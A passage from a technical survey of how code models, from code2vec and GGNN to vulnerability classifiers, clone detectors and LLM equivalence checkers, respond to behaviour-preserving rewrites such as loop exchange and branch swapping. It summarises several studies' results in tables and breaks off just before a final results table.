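Rabin and colleagues trained three networks, code2vec, code2seq and the graph network GGNN, on three collections of Java projects. Java-Small holds about 700,000 methods, Java-Med about 4 million and Java-Large about 16 million. None of the nine models was very accurate, with F1 scores between 25 and 59 on a scale of 0 to 100 that gives credit for each correct word in a name.

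Loop exchange changes each network's input differently. For code2vec and code2seq, paths that ran through the for node now run through a while node, but paths that stay inside the loop body don't change.

code2vec has one learned vector for each complete path. The path through the while node has its own vector, and nothing in the design makes it resemble the old one. The network can learn that the two paths mean much the same only from training methods that contain them. code2seq builds the vector for a path node by node, so two paths that differ in a node or two have more in common from the start. It also produces the name word by word, while code2vec picks a whole name from a list.

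In GGNN's graph, loop exchange replaces the loop node and moves its neighbours, but the extra links that show where a value comes from stay much the same. Rabin and colleagues had to rebuild the step that adds these links, and they included seven of the original design's ten kinds of link.

### How often the names changed

The table gives the prediction change rate for one-site rewriting.

| Rewrite | Variants | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
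|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop exchange | 78,358 | 52.25% | 44.01% | 33.22% |
| Switch to if | 15,263 | 38.42% | 32.78% | 44.82% |
| Renaming a variable | 1,810,896 | 44.85% | 48.46% | 33.39% |

These are averages over the three collections, weighted by the number of variants. Java-Large counts most because it supplied 63% of the loop variants and 73% of the switch variants.

These networks give the same answer whenever they are given the same input, so the changes in their answers come from the edits. If the edits preserved the programs' behaviour, the answers depend on how the code is written. Rabin and colleagues checked that their edits preserved behaviour by reviewing their tool's code and inspecting a sample of variants.

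An earlier version of the study, *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, reports that code2vec's prediction changed on 3,064 of 5,160 loop variants from Java-Small. The later paper gives the same rate on the same number of variants, so the two results are not independent evidence.

### Correct and wrong names

Most of the changes happened on methods that the network had already named wrongly. Depending on the rewrite and the collection, the rewrites changed 1.90% to 8.58% of GGNN's correct names and 31.05% to 62.01% of its wrong ones. For code2vec, the ranges were 10.45% to 42.86% of correct names and 38.18% to 76.00% of wrong ones. The 42.86% is less alarming than it looks because it is three names out of seven, from the few switch statements in Java-Small.

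The paper's figures for the five transitions, pooled over the three collections, give this picture for loop exchange:

| Loop exchange | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change rate | 52.3% | 44.0% | 33.2% |
| Correct names that became wrong | 15.1% | 12.8% | 3.4% |
| Accuracy before the rewrite | 17.3% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| Accuracy after the rewrite | 16.4% | 16.5% | 16.9% |

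Loop exchange changed more than half of the names code2vec predicted but lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. In about 95% of those changes, the original name was already wrong. GGNN became slightly more accurate because more of its names went from wrong to correct than from correct to wrong.

A tool that loses 15% of its correct answers when somebody rewrites a loop is still unreliable, even if it gains nearly as many elsewhere. But loop exchange did not ruin half of the network's correct answers, as "52% of predictions changed" could be read to mean.

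Rabin and colleagues also report that F1 scores fell after the rewrites, but this is hard to interpret because they compare the variants with the whole test set, including methods that a given rewrite cannot change. On Java-Large, for example, code2vec scored 37.65 on the whole test set and 62.60 on the variants with switch statements replaced, while GGNN scored 55.23 and 22.24. These differences cannot be attributed to the rewrite alone, because methods that contain a switch differ from methods in general.

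### Why the graph network did worst on switch statements

Of the networks tested, GGNN changed its predictions least often under loop exchange but most often when a switch became a chain of ifs. Rabin and colleagues suggest that networks with information about data and control dependencies cope better with rewrites, which would fit the loop result. For the switch result, they tentatively propose that GGNN is sensitive to removed and added nodes because it combines information node by node. However, loop exchange also removes and adds nodes, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

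The bad average comes mostly from Java-Large. On Java-Small, GGNN was by far the steadiest of the three on switch statements (31%, against 69% for code2vec and 62% for code2seq), and on Java-Med it was close to code2seq. The Java-Large results look like this when split by whether the original name was correct:

| Switch to if, Java-Large | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before the rewrite | 54% | 58% | 10% |
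| Changed, among correct names | 10% | 9% | 3% |
| Changed, among wrong names | 54% | 56% | 50% |
| Changed, all names | 30% | 29% | 46% |

GGNN changed a smaller share of its correct names than the other two networks did, and also a smaller share of its wrong names. Its overall rate of change is still the highest, because 90% of its names were wrong and wrong names change easily. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The paper doesn't address the remaining question on Java-Large, which is why GGNN was so inaccurate on methods with switch statements.

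A changed answer is evidence that the model depends on the form of the code, but it doesn't show why. The new form may have been rare in the training data, the rewrite may have made the method longer, or the model may have already been close to guessing. Telling these apart takes a different experiment, such as one that varies how common a form is in the training data.

### Several loops, longer methods and more training data

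Rewriting every eligible site in a method changed more of code2vec's and code2seq's answers than rewriting one site at a time. For GGNN, the difference was small, and on Java-Med and Java-Large, loop exchange changed slightly fewer answers when applied at every site than at one site.

The two groups probably contain different methods, so comparing them doesn't establish that each additional rewritten loop makes code2vec and code2seq more likely to change their answers. In Java-Small, 246 methods have a switch that the tool can rewrite, yet the all-site group has only 13 variants, as expected if it included only methods with at least two switches. Methods with several sites tend to be long, and both networks changed their answers more often on long methods anyway.

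A further experiment keeps the methods the same. Rabin and colleagues took methods with at least four eligible sites and rewrote a random quarter, half or three quarters of them. For the 2,899 such methods with loops in Java-Large, the change rates barely moved:

| Share of sites rewritten | code2vec, loops | code2seq, loops | GGNN, loops | code2vec, variables | code2seq, variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
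| 25% | 79.77% | 56.00% | 25.96% | 45.62% | 43.23% |
| 50% | 79.02% | 56.79% | 27.41% | 53.32% | 53.99% |
| 75% | 78.57% | 56.92% | 27.05% | 56.98% | 58.83% |

Renaming more variables changed more answers, but rewriting more loops did not. For these methods, rewriting one loop in four had about the same effect as rewriting three in four.

More training data seems to help code2vec and code2seq. Under loop exchange, code2vec's change rate was 59% on Java-Small, 63% on Java-Med and 47% on Java-Large, and code2seq's fell from 53% to 45% to 43%. GGNN showed no such trend (32%, 37% and 32%). The improvement in code2vec was mainly in its correct answers, where the change rate fell from 28% on Java-Small to 13% on Java-Large. Among its wrong answers, the rate fell only from 60% to 56%. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of dataset size, because each collection has its own test projects,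 and Java-Small has only one.

### Method naming with language models

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code Semantics*, repeated the naming task with four language models: Code Llama, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-Coder and MagicCoder. They worried that a model might do badly on code unlike its training data, so they first had each model write its own Java and Python solutions to the 164 short problems of HumanEval, a common programming benchmark. Each model then named its own code before and after an edit.

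The four behaviour-preserving edits were loop exchange, the branch swap, variable renaming and parameter reordering. Averaged over the four edits and four models, 62% of the names the models gave stayed identical in Java and 48% in Python. These figures count a synonym as a change. When the researchers gave credit for shared words, similarity was 0.80 in Java and 0.72 in Python, on a scale from 0 to 1.

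As a control, the study also included four edits that change what the program does, such as negating a condition without swapping the if and else blocks. Rabin and colleagues had no such control.

| Names that changed | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| After edits that preserve behaviour | 38% | 52% |
| After edits that change behaviour | 54% | 59% |

In Python, the models changed the name almost as often when a rewrite preserved the program's behaviour as when it altered that behaviour. This is a worse result than the 52% alone, because it suggests that the name changes had little to do with behaviour.

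The same models looked very stable when Nguyen and colleagues asked for a summary of the code instead of a name. The summaries before and after a behaviour-preserving edit had an average similarity of about 0.9, which an invariance test on its own would count as a success. But the similarity was also about 0.9 when the edit changed the behaviour. In one case, the researchers negated both conditions in a method that tests for prime numbers, so that it returned false for every number from 2 upwards, and Code Llama still described it as a test for primes.

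### Vulnerability classifiers

A vulnerability classifier labels a function as vulnerable or not. Researchers often test these classifiers on rewritten code, but the rewrites seldom change loops or branches. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) applied 11 edits to six classifiers and found average losses of 0.025 in accuracy on one dataset and 0.043 in F1 on another, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Inserting or reordering statements lowered scores the most. The catalogue by Hort and colleagues credits that study with no edits that change a loop or a branch. *LLMxCPG* (2025) tested a newer detector with four edits from the 2023 study: renaming parameters, inserting code that never runs, moving the body into a separate function and deleting comments. A detector can do well on all four and still depend on how loops are written.

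The best separate figures for loops and branches come from *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025). Its test set has 23,144 C and C++ functions, of which 694 are vulnerable. One-site rewriting with four edits produced 48,182 variants. The study then compared the performance of several trained classifiers on the originals and on the variants:

| Rewrite | Average loss of performance |
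|---|---|
| Branch swap | 15.8% |
| Splitting a compound condition | 1.3% |
| Loop exchange | moderate, between the other two |
| Reversing a comparison, such as `a < b` to `b > a` | moderate, between the other two |

The study's main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable functions that a classifier flags and the share of safe functions that it clears. Guessing scores 50%. Five small classifiers averaged 74.4% on the original functions, so a loss of 15.8% would remove about half of their lead over guessing if the figure is relative, or about two thirds if it is in percentage points.

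By comparison, replacing every variable name and string with a placeholder lowered performance by only about 1% on average. So these classifiers depended much more on the order of the branches than on names, whereas for Rabin and colleagues' networks, renaming mattered about as much as loop exchange. Although the average drop was small, renaming changed the classifiers' errors, as they raised fewer false alarms but missed more vulnerable functions.

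The study suggests that the branch swap does the most harm because it moves blocks of code, separating lines that belong together. This is plausible but untested. Function length could also explain the result, because most of the small classifiers can take in only 512 tokens, or word fragments, and cut off the rest. Swapping two long blocks changes which part of the function the classifier receives, which would affect even a classifier that handled branches perfectly. In 27% of 5,480 pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, the two were identical after the cut.

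The comparison may also involve different sets of functions, since only functions with an if-else can have their branches swapped, and those may be harder to judge even before the swap. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because splitting conditions also works only on functions with branches, and it caused a drop of only 1.3%.

The models in this average differed widely. UniXcoder, a small model with 125 million parameters, lost only 0.1% on average across the four edits, so a classifier of this size need not be sensitive to branches.

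### Agents that search for vulnerabilities

Much stronger systems are also sensitive to how branches are written. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, 2026) tested nine combinations of a language model and the software that runs it as an agent, with models including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5.2. Each agent received a whole codebase with a known vulnerability and had to produce an input that triggers it, which is harder to get right by luck than a yes-or-no answer. The instructions allowed the agents to read the code but not run it.

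The researchers collected 21 kinds of edit from changes programmers made to C and C++ projects. Two of them rewrite branches. One replaces nested ifs with guard clauses, which leave a function early when a condition fails, and the other replaces a chain of conditions with a lookup table.

| Version of the code | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 32.8% |
| Guard clauses | about 21% |
| Lookup table | about 21% |
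| All 21 edits from real projects | 19.1% |
| Six edits from older robustness tests | 26.9% |

The branch edits lowered the success rate by about a third, slightly less than the average edit from real projects did. The six older edits include turning if-else into switch, turning loops into recursion, renaming, reformatting, deleting comments and adding dead code.

These edits are far larger than a single loop exchange. A language model made the guard-clause edit, which changed a median of 2,223 lines in 61 files, so other things may have changed too. Zhu and colleagues ran each project's tests, compared outputs on inputs collected over 48 hours of automated testing, and confirmed that the vulnerability was still there. They also inspected 63 edited codebases by hand and found 58 equivalent to the originals. The other five differed only in how they handled null values.

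The choice of tasks could have exaggerated the drop, because the researchers kept only vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol had already found in the original code, which favours the original over any edited version. They therefore repeated the test on eight randomly chosen tasks without that filter. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 66.7% to an average of 36.6% across the 21 edits, similar to the fall from 63.3% to 36.8% in the main test.

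## Tests that ask whether two programs do the same thing

Clone detectors check whether two pieces of code do the same job. They are useful when one copy of the code has a bug and the others may need the same fix. The hard cases are semantic clones, which do the same job but look different, such as `sum_even` and the Python expression `sum(n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0)`.

To test a detector for invariance, researchers rewrite one program of each pair, which leaves the right answer unchanged.

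Equivalence checking is stricter than clone detection because two programs count as equivalent only if they give the same output for every input. The second program is often a rewritten copy of the first, so the model has to judge whether the rewrite changed the program's behaviour. A copy of `sum_even` that skips the first number in the list still looks like a clone and has nearly the same purpose, but it isn't equivalent. A model that recognises only a program's general purpose can therefore do well at clone detection and fail at equivalence checking.

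### Clone detectors under 51 rewrites

*Challenging Machine Learning-Based Clone Detectors via Semantic-Preserving Code Transformations* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces CloneGen, a tool that takes fifteen simple edits and searches for combinations of them that make a detector miss a clone. This kind of search can prove that a detector is easy to fool, but it doesn't measure how often the detector would fail on code not chosen to fool it.

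Xu and colleagues instead applied their 51 operators wherever they fitted and tested 14 detectors on BigCloneBench, Google Code Jam and OJClone. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported clones that are real) with recall (the share of real clones that are found). In a detailed comparison of ten of these detectors, 25 combinations of detector and dataset scored above 90% F1 on the original code. Applying all 51 operators together lowered F1 by at least 10 points in 19 of those 25.

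The table gives the F1 scores of seven detectors before and after, for one random choice of edits:

| Detector | BigCloneBench | Google Code Jam | OJClone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 94.0 → 78.5 | 94.1 → 19.9 | 99.7 → 52.9 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 94.5 → 83.4 | 94.8 → 11.8 | 99.3 → 64.9 |
| ASTNN | 95.9 → 88.6 | 93.0 → 28.8 | 97.2 → 73.8 |
| xASTNN | 96.6 → 88.6 | 92.9 → 15.7 | 99.3 → 90.4 |
| DSFM | 96.5 → 53.5 | 97.3 → 7.6 | 99.6 → 84.7 |
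| FA-AST | 91.7 → 83.5 | 99.0 → 43.5 | 94.6 → 77.5 |
| Jev | 39.7 → 38.4 | 99.8 → 91.4 | 93.6 → 92.5 |

GraphCodeBERT is related to CodeBERT and also uses information about where values come from. ASTNN, xASTNN and DSFM cut the syntax tree into smaller trees, and FA-AST adds links for control flow and data flow. Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, is a prompted language model.

Scores drop sharply on Google Code Jam. Four detectors could not have scored above about 32.7% there, even with the best possible cut-off between "clone" and "not a clone". Calling every pair a clone would give about the same score if slightly under a fifth of the pairs were clones, so these four detectors' answers were probably useless for telling clones from other pairs.

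These results cannot be attributed to loops or branches in particular, because the 51 operators also rename variables, replace constants, wrap expressions in pointless arithmetic and insert redundant statements. Some of these edits cause many errors on their own. For example, renaming 15 identifiers in one Google Code Jam program made CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT reject all 21 clone pairs that they had previously recognised.

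### Rewriting only the for loops

Xu and colleagues also ran matched tests to compare individual rewrites fairly. They edited the same places in the same programs, the same number of times, and varied only the form of the new code. For example, a for loop can become a while loop or a do-while loop with a guard in front.

On Google Code Jam, rewriting the for loops into either of two target forms lowered ASTNN's F1 by 69.79 points from its usual 92.99%. Applying all 51 operators together lowered it by 64.23 points, about as much as the loop edit alone.

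CodeBERT lost only about one point from for-loop rewriting. It lost 74 points on this dataset under all 51 operators, so almost all of that loss must come from other edits or from combinations of edits. The two detectors have similarly poor composite scores (28.8% and 19.9%), but for-loop rewriting can explain only the other detector's.

Although CodeBERT's loss was small, the two target forms broke largely different pairs, with an overlap of 0.38, where 1 would mean exactly the same pairs. Testing only one form would have given a result correct to within a point but missed many of the pairs that the other form breaks. This also makes it harder to claim that CodeBERT has learned to ignore the choice of loop. It is more accurate to say that few of its answers depend on that choice, and that which ones do depends on the replacement.

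Xu and colleagues do not explain why ASTNN collapsed. ASTNN processes programs in batches and pads the shorter ones with zeros to match the longest, and the zeros can affect its answers. Padding that depends on the other pairs in a batch does not cause the loss under all 51 operators, because that loss grew slightly, from 64.23 to 66.18 points, when Xu and colleagues processed one pair at a time. Such padding could still contribute to the loss under the loop edits alone, since a loop rewrite may add statements and so change the amount of padding, and they don't report the same check for those edits.

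ASTNN's two losses are identical, but they would probably differ by at least a few hundredths of a point if the form of the new loop mattered. It seems more likely that the damage comes from removing the for loop, whatever replaces it. ASTNN turns each statement into a small tree and then processes these trees in order. A Google Code Jam contest program typically has a for loop that goes through the test cases and prints a line for each, so most of the training programs would share a for statement near the start. Nobody has tested this explanation. ASTNN lost only 7 points on BigCloneBench under all 51 operators, so the dataset may contribute as much to the loss as the design does.

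The operators include edits between if-else and ternary. Xu and colleagues publish no separate scores for these edits, even though an earlier version of the paper used this rewrite to illustrate a semantic clone, with `return a > 0 ? a : b;` in place of an if and an else.

That earlier version, which tested 11 detectors on BigCloneBench with eight broader operators, does compare directions. Turning `for` loops into `while` or `do-while` loops generally hurt more detectors than the reverse, and turning `if` into `switch` consistently hurt more detectors than turning `switch` into `if`. These comparisons count detectors and don't give the size of each loss. An edit can also make two programs look more alike, and seven of the 11 detectors improved under at least one loop rewrite and six under at least one rewrite of conditions.

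### Missed clones and false alarms

A detector can miss a clone or report one that isn't there, and F1 combines both kinds of error into one score. For someone fixing a bug in every copy, missing a clone is worse because it leaves a bug in place, while a false alarm only wastes time.

The earlier version of the study gives precision and recall separately. After all eight operators, the results on BigCloneBench were:

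| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ASTNN | 97.2 → 80.3 | 94.1 → 99.6 |
| xASTNN | 99.8 → 79.7 | 93.5 → 99.8 |
| CodeBERT | 94.6 → 82.1 | 93.5 → 85.2 |
| FA-AST | 90.4 → 57.9 | 93.0 → 76.7 |
| DSFM | 96.3 → 56.4 | 96.7 → 50.8 |
| Llama (prompted) | 54.5 → 42.7 | 85.0 → 22.0 |

After the rewrite, ASTNN and xASTNN found more of the real clones but also reported many more false ones. Llama instead missed more real clones, 78% compared with 15% before the rewrite. On a test made only of clone pairs, ASTNN would have appeared perfectly robust, and even improved.

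In the current version of the study, Xu and colleagues made five edits to one contest program, wrapping some of its integers in arithmetic that has no effect. For example, the loop condition `i < T` became `((i) - 0) < ((T) * 1)`. The program belongs to 283 pairs that are not clones because the other programs solve different problems. The edits raised the number of false alarms, in which a model mistakes such a pair for clones. GraphCodeBERT judged all 283 pairs correctly before the edits and 203 afterward, while CodeBERT fell from 277 to 205.

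Most detectors score each pair of programs and call it a clone if the score is above a cut-off, so some errors come from the cut-off rather than the scores. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how often a random clone pair scores higher than a random pair of unrelated programs, where guessing gives 50%. On OJClone, ASTNN still ranked the pairs correctly 98% of the time with all 51 operators in use, although its F1 had dropped by 23 points. On Google Code Jam, the figure fell to between 37% and 57% for seven of the eight trained detectors with available scores, so no cut-off could separate clones from unrelated programs well.

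Jev's ranking, by contrast, hardly changed on any of the three datasets. Its F1 on BigCloneBench is poor both before and after the edits (39.7% and 38.4%), but a better cut-off would have raised the second figure to 78.4%. Xu and colleagues used the correct answers to find that cut-off, so 78.4% is an upper limit that a user without those answers might not reach. The labels may also contribute to the low F1, because BigCloneBench defines clones more loosely than strict equivalence, and a model that applies a stricter standard would reject many pairs that the dataset counts as clones.

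Length is also part of the problem, because CodeBERT can take in only a limited amount of code and rewriting usually makes programs longer. Among clone pairs from Google Code Jam that CodeBERT had judged correctly, it changed its answer on about 16% when the edits pushed the code past the estimated limit, and on about 9% when the code stayed within it.

### Why a test needs faulty rewrites

An equivalence test built by rewriting programs contains only equivalent pairs unless someone adds others, whereas clone detection datasets already include pairs that are not clones. If a researcher rewrites the loops in 100 programs without changing what the programs do, and asks whether each variant is equivalent to its original, a model that always answers "yes" gets 100%.

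A model that always answers "yes" scores 100% on a test that contains only safe rewrites. The test should therefore include faulty rewrites, which change what the program does, as Nguyen and colleagues included for method names. With 100 safe and 100 faulty pairs, the same model scores 50%. The faulty rewrites also have to be checked, because an edit that breaks only code that never runs leaves the program equivalent, and "yes" is then the correct answer.

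*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) introduced the CETBench benchmark, which includes both safe and faulty rewrites. DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, classified 99.5% of the safely rewritten programs and all of the faulty ones as equivalent to their originals. It also classified about 97% of pairs that solve entirely different problems as equivalent.

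A model's bias can vary. The same researchers found that DeepSeek-Coder answered "not equivalent" for almost all of EquiBench's Python pairs. The prompt can also cause bias. Qwen2.5-Coder had correctly labelled nearly all unrelated programs as different, but it labelled at least 94% of them equivalent after Oza and colleagues added four worked examples of each answer to the prompt. They suspect that the prompt's greater length caused the change.

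### Safe and faulty versions of the same edit

CETBench has seven kinds of edit, and each comes in a safe and a faulty version. The faulty branch swap negates the condition but leaves the blocks where they are. Applied to `sum_even`, it would look like this:

```python
        # Faulty branch swap
        if not n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total += 0
```

The faulty function adds up the odd numbers, so it returns 4 for [1, 2, 3, 4] instead of 6. For loop exchange, the faulty version contains a small mistake in the counter or the stopping condition. In Oza and colleagues' example, a loop that should print the numbers from 0 to 9 starts at 1. Other edits follow the same principle. For example, a faulty renaming changes a variable's name in only some of the places it appears.

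The programs are Python solutions to easy problems from programming contests. Each pair starts as two identical programs, two different correct solutions to the same problem, a correct and an incorrect solution, or solutions to different problems. The researchers then applied one to five edits at random. They kept a safe edit only if the program still passed all the problem's tests, and a faulty one only if at least one test failed.

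The pairs that began as identical programs are the cleanest test, because the edits are the only difference between the two programs. Before any edit, the models recognised practically all of them as equivalent. Afterwards, they gave the right answer on these shares of the pairs:

| Model | Safe edits | Faulty edits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.0% | 0.2% |
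| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 98.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5% | 93.0% |

On the safe edits alone, the three small models look as good as GPT-5-nano and better than GPT-5.1, but the faulty edits reverse the ranking. Most of the brittleness that Oza and colleagues describe comes from the models missing changes in what the program does. The models rarely mark a safe edit as faulty.

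Small differences in the table mean little. Each cell covers 200 pairs, so the 2.5-point gap between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.1 on faulty edits is only five pairs. The test programs also come from only eight contest problems, so the pairs are not fully independent.

Oza and colleagues also tested five of the seven edits one at a time. They chose the five that were quickest to generate, and loop exchange was not among them, so CETBench has no separate score for it. It does have one for the branch swap. Again on pairs that began as identical programs:

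| Model | Safe branch swap | Faulty branch swap | Safe renaming | Faulty renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 100% | 1.0% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.0% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 92.5% | 23.2% | 100% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 60.1% | 100% | 79.0% |

No model wrongly rejected a safe renaming, but three of the four rejected 5% to 8% of the safe branch swaps. GPT-4o was also worse at noticing a faulty swap than a faulty renaming. Its branch-swap figures are identical in every category to those for another edit, which rewrites a condition without moving the blocks, so they need some caution because one row may be a copy of the other.

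A faulty renaming is easier to notice because it often leaves a variable with no assigned value. When Oza and colleagues excluded renaming, GPT-4o's score on faulty edits fell from 81.0% to 75.5% for pairs that began as identical programs, and from 77.4% to 65.5% for pairs that began as two different correct solutions. A benchmark's average therefore depends on how many of its faulty edits are easy to spot.

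The pairs that start as two different solutions are harder to interpret. GPT-5.1 classified only 57.1% of them as equivalent before any edit and 54.8% after safe edits, so its apparent weakness has almost nothing to do with rewriting. It may not be a weakness at all, because the question in the prompt is whether the outputs match for any input, and the prompt omits the problem statement, which would specify the allowed inputs. Two correct contest solutions may treat an empty list or a negative number differently, and then "not equivalent" is the right answer to that question, even though the benchmark counts it as wrong.

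Models can also answer the same pairs correctly for the wrong reason. After a faulty edit to one of two different solutions, the expected answer is "not equivalent". Oza and colleagues examined the written reasoning and found that models often gave this answer because the algorithms were different, without mentioning the fault. A model that calls all dissimilar programs different would therefore pass this control. To rule this out, the faulty edits must be made to otherwise identical programs.

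### Faulty edits that leave the loop alone

Two other benchmarks include loop exchange but don't pair it with a faulty version. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) introduces SeqCoBench, which is built from short Python functions. The edits that preserve behavior are loop exchange in both directions, renaming, adding dead code and swapping the sides of a comparison (`a > b` becomes `b < a`). Most of the edits that change behavior replace a single operator or value, such as `+` with `-`, `and` with `or`, or `True` with `False`. The remaining non-equivalent pairs match a function with an unrelated one.

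In this design, every pair with a new kind of loop is equivalent, so a model could learn to label any pair with a changed loop equivalent without checking the counter. It would then wrongly accept the loop that starts at 1. CETBench would reveal this mistake, but SeqCoBench would not.

The unrelated functions weaken the control further, because telling a function that reverses a string from one that finds prime numbers doesn't require any attention to detail. Maveli and colleagues created five such pairs for each of the 341 functions in the test set, so they account for 1,705 of the 2,555 altered pairs, or two thirds.

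Maveli and colleagues tested open models from 2023 and 2024, and the models did badly. They were scored by average precision, which is high if a model ranks the equivalent pairs above the others. Ranking the pairs at random would give about 42%, the share of pairs that are equivalent. The 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama reached 70.9%, but the 34-billion-parameter version got 46.6%, and the three StarCoder2 models got between 33.9% and 50.8%. ChrF, a simple measure of how many short character sequences two texts share, reached 55.3%.

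For each edit, Maveli and colleagues also report how confidently the models gave the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across the eight prompted models, loop exchange averages 14.3, the lowest of the six safe edits, while the others range from 15.1 to 16.9. These figures measure confidence rather than accuracy and depend heavily on how high a model scores in general, so the small gap is weak evidence that loops are harder. Maveli and colleagues did not check that the rewritten programs compile, which matters more for loop exchange than for renaming.

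A test without faulty edits would have made their fine-tuning look almost completely successful. After training on other edits, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 96.0 on loop exchange, up from 12.6, but it scored 3.2 on the faulty edit, changed comparison operators.

Oza and colleagues later ran three of their models on SeqCoBench. Qwen2.5-Coder correctly classified 92.9% of the equivalent pairs and 92.2% of the others, although it had detected only 30.5% of the faulty edits to identical programs in CETBench. The unrelated functions in SeqCoBench explain only part of this difference. If the pairs had the same mix as the published test set, Qwen2.5-Coder must have detected at least three quarters of the operator changes. These changes are single edits to short functions, whereas a fault in CETBench can appear among four other edits.

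### Newer models and harder questions

*SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, October 2026) combines the two approaches. It applies one to five edits in a row, at most one of them faulty, to 418 short functions from the same source as SeqCoBench. Its nine edits include rewriting a counting for loop as a while loop. The four faulty ones again change operators or swap `True` and `False`. None of them rewrites a loop, so the loophole for loops remains. As in CETBench, tests had to confirm the effect of every edit.

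They then asked five models three questions about a balanced set of 4,500 program pairs: whether the two programs are equivalent, which edit changed the behaviour if they aren't, and which edits, in which order, lead from one program to the other.

| Model | Equivalent or not | Which edit broke it | Full list of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.7% | 93.5% | 26.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2% | 97.1% | 39.3% |
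| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.7% | 54.4% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 22.7% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.5% | 61.1% | 20.0% |

The two largest models have practically solved the first question for functions of this size, a large improvement on the near-random rankings of 2024. The main results pool all the safe edits, so they don't show performance on loop exchange separately. But half of the pairs are equivalent, so an error rate of 0.3% rules out a serious weakness on any common edit.

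GPT-4.1-nano has the opposite bias to DeepSeek-Coder. It got 99.3% of the altered pairs right but only 11.6% of the equivalent ones, because it nearly always answered "not equivalent". The prompt contained one worked example, and its answer was also "no". Without the example, the model's score on equivalent pairs rose to 31.2%, so the example was only part of the cause. A test with only altered pairs would have made this model look excellent, so a benchmark needs both kinds.

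Models that score similarly on the first question can differ on the second. Mistral-Small-24B judged equivalence correctly 94.7% of the time but identified the responsible edit in only 54.4% of the altered pairs. GPT-4.1-nano did better on this second question, despite its poor equivalence score. Apparently it could often find the fault when the prompt stated that there was one, but could not identify pairs that had no fault.

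Much of the progress depends on letting the model reason before it answers. Qwen3-235B scored 88.0% when it answered directly and 99.6% when prompted to reason step by step. Its accuracy without reasoning fell from 98.3% after one edit to 79.3% after five, while the number of edits made almost no difference when it reasoned first.

In CETBench, reasoning helped GPT-5.1 in a similar way. It accepted 99.5% of the safely rewritten programs, up from 90.5%, and its score on faulty ones stayed at 93.0%. GPT-4o got worse with reasoning, catching 65.5% of the faulty programs instead of 81.0%. In one case, the original program counts the 1s and 2s in a list, and the faulty version adds to the wrong counter inside the loop. GPT-4o answered correctly when it had to reply in one word, but incorrectly after working through the code. Oza and colleagues concluded from 50 such cases that GPT-4o's reasoning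 often described what the program was meant to do and missed the fault.

Listing the seven edits in the prompt, with a safe and a faulty example of each, did not help GPT-4o either. It caught only 58.0% of the faults.

The newest model in either benchmark is GPT-5.1, from November 2025, so the scores don't directly measure the strongest models of late 2026. Those models could hardly improve on 99.7% on short functions. A more informative test would use longer programs and add a faulty version of loop exchange, such as one that misplaces the update after a `continue`, so that a model has to follow the loop to answer correctly.

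## Tests that ask what a rewritten program outputs

In an output prediction test, a model receives a program and an input and must state the result without running the code. For `sum_even`, it might have to complete the line `assert sum_even([1, 2, 3, 4]) == ???`, where the correct answer is 6.

Researchers often treat predicting a program's output as a direct test of whether a model understands code. Running the program gives the exact answer, so there is no need to judge whether a synonym counts or how alike two clones must be. A behaviour-preserving rewrite leaves that answer unchanged. Most outputs are also hard to guess, except when the program outputs True or False.

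Variants are easier to check in these tests than in others because a variant only has to produce the same output as the original on the input in the question. Researchers can confirm this by running both programs. A rewriting mistake that affects only other inputs does not make the expected answer wrong.

However, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model followed the code. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a Java program with a method called `binomialCoefficient`, which computes a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose 2 things out of 3. A language model recognised the name and applied the textbook formula instead of tracing the code. It would probably have given the same answer if the code had contained a bug.

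Most of the tests below use two benchmarks from 2024. CRUXEval has 800 short Python functions, all called `f` and written by the language model Code Llama. LiveCodeBench has 479 output prediction questions about people's solutions to contest problems. According to *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), these questions come from only 85 solutions, so a rewrite that causes trouble in one solution can affect five or six questions.

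### Nine models and five edits

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska published their study in May 2025 with six small models. Their 2026 revision covers nine, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 (November 2025). The five edits are loop exchange (`for` to `while`), branch swapping, loop unrolling, renaming, and comparison mirroring (`n % 2 == 0` becomes `0 == n % 2`). Each edit produces up to two variants per program. Most models get up to five attempts with feedback, but Mistral and SemCoder get only one.

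The table gives the share of all programs in each benchmark that a model got right, in per cent:

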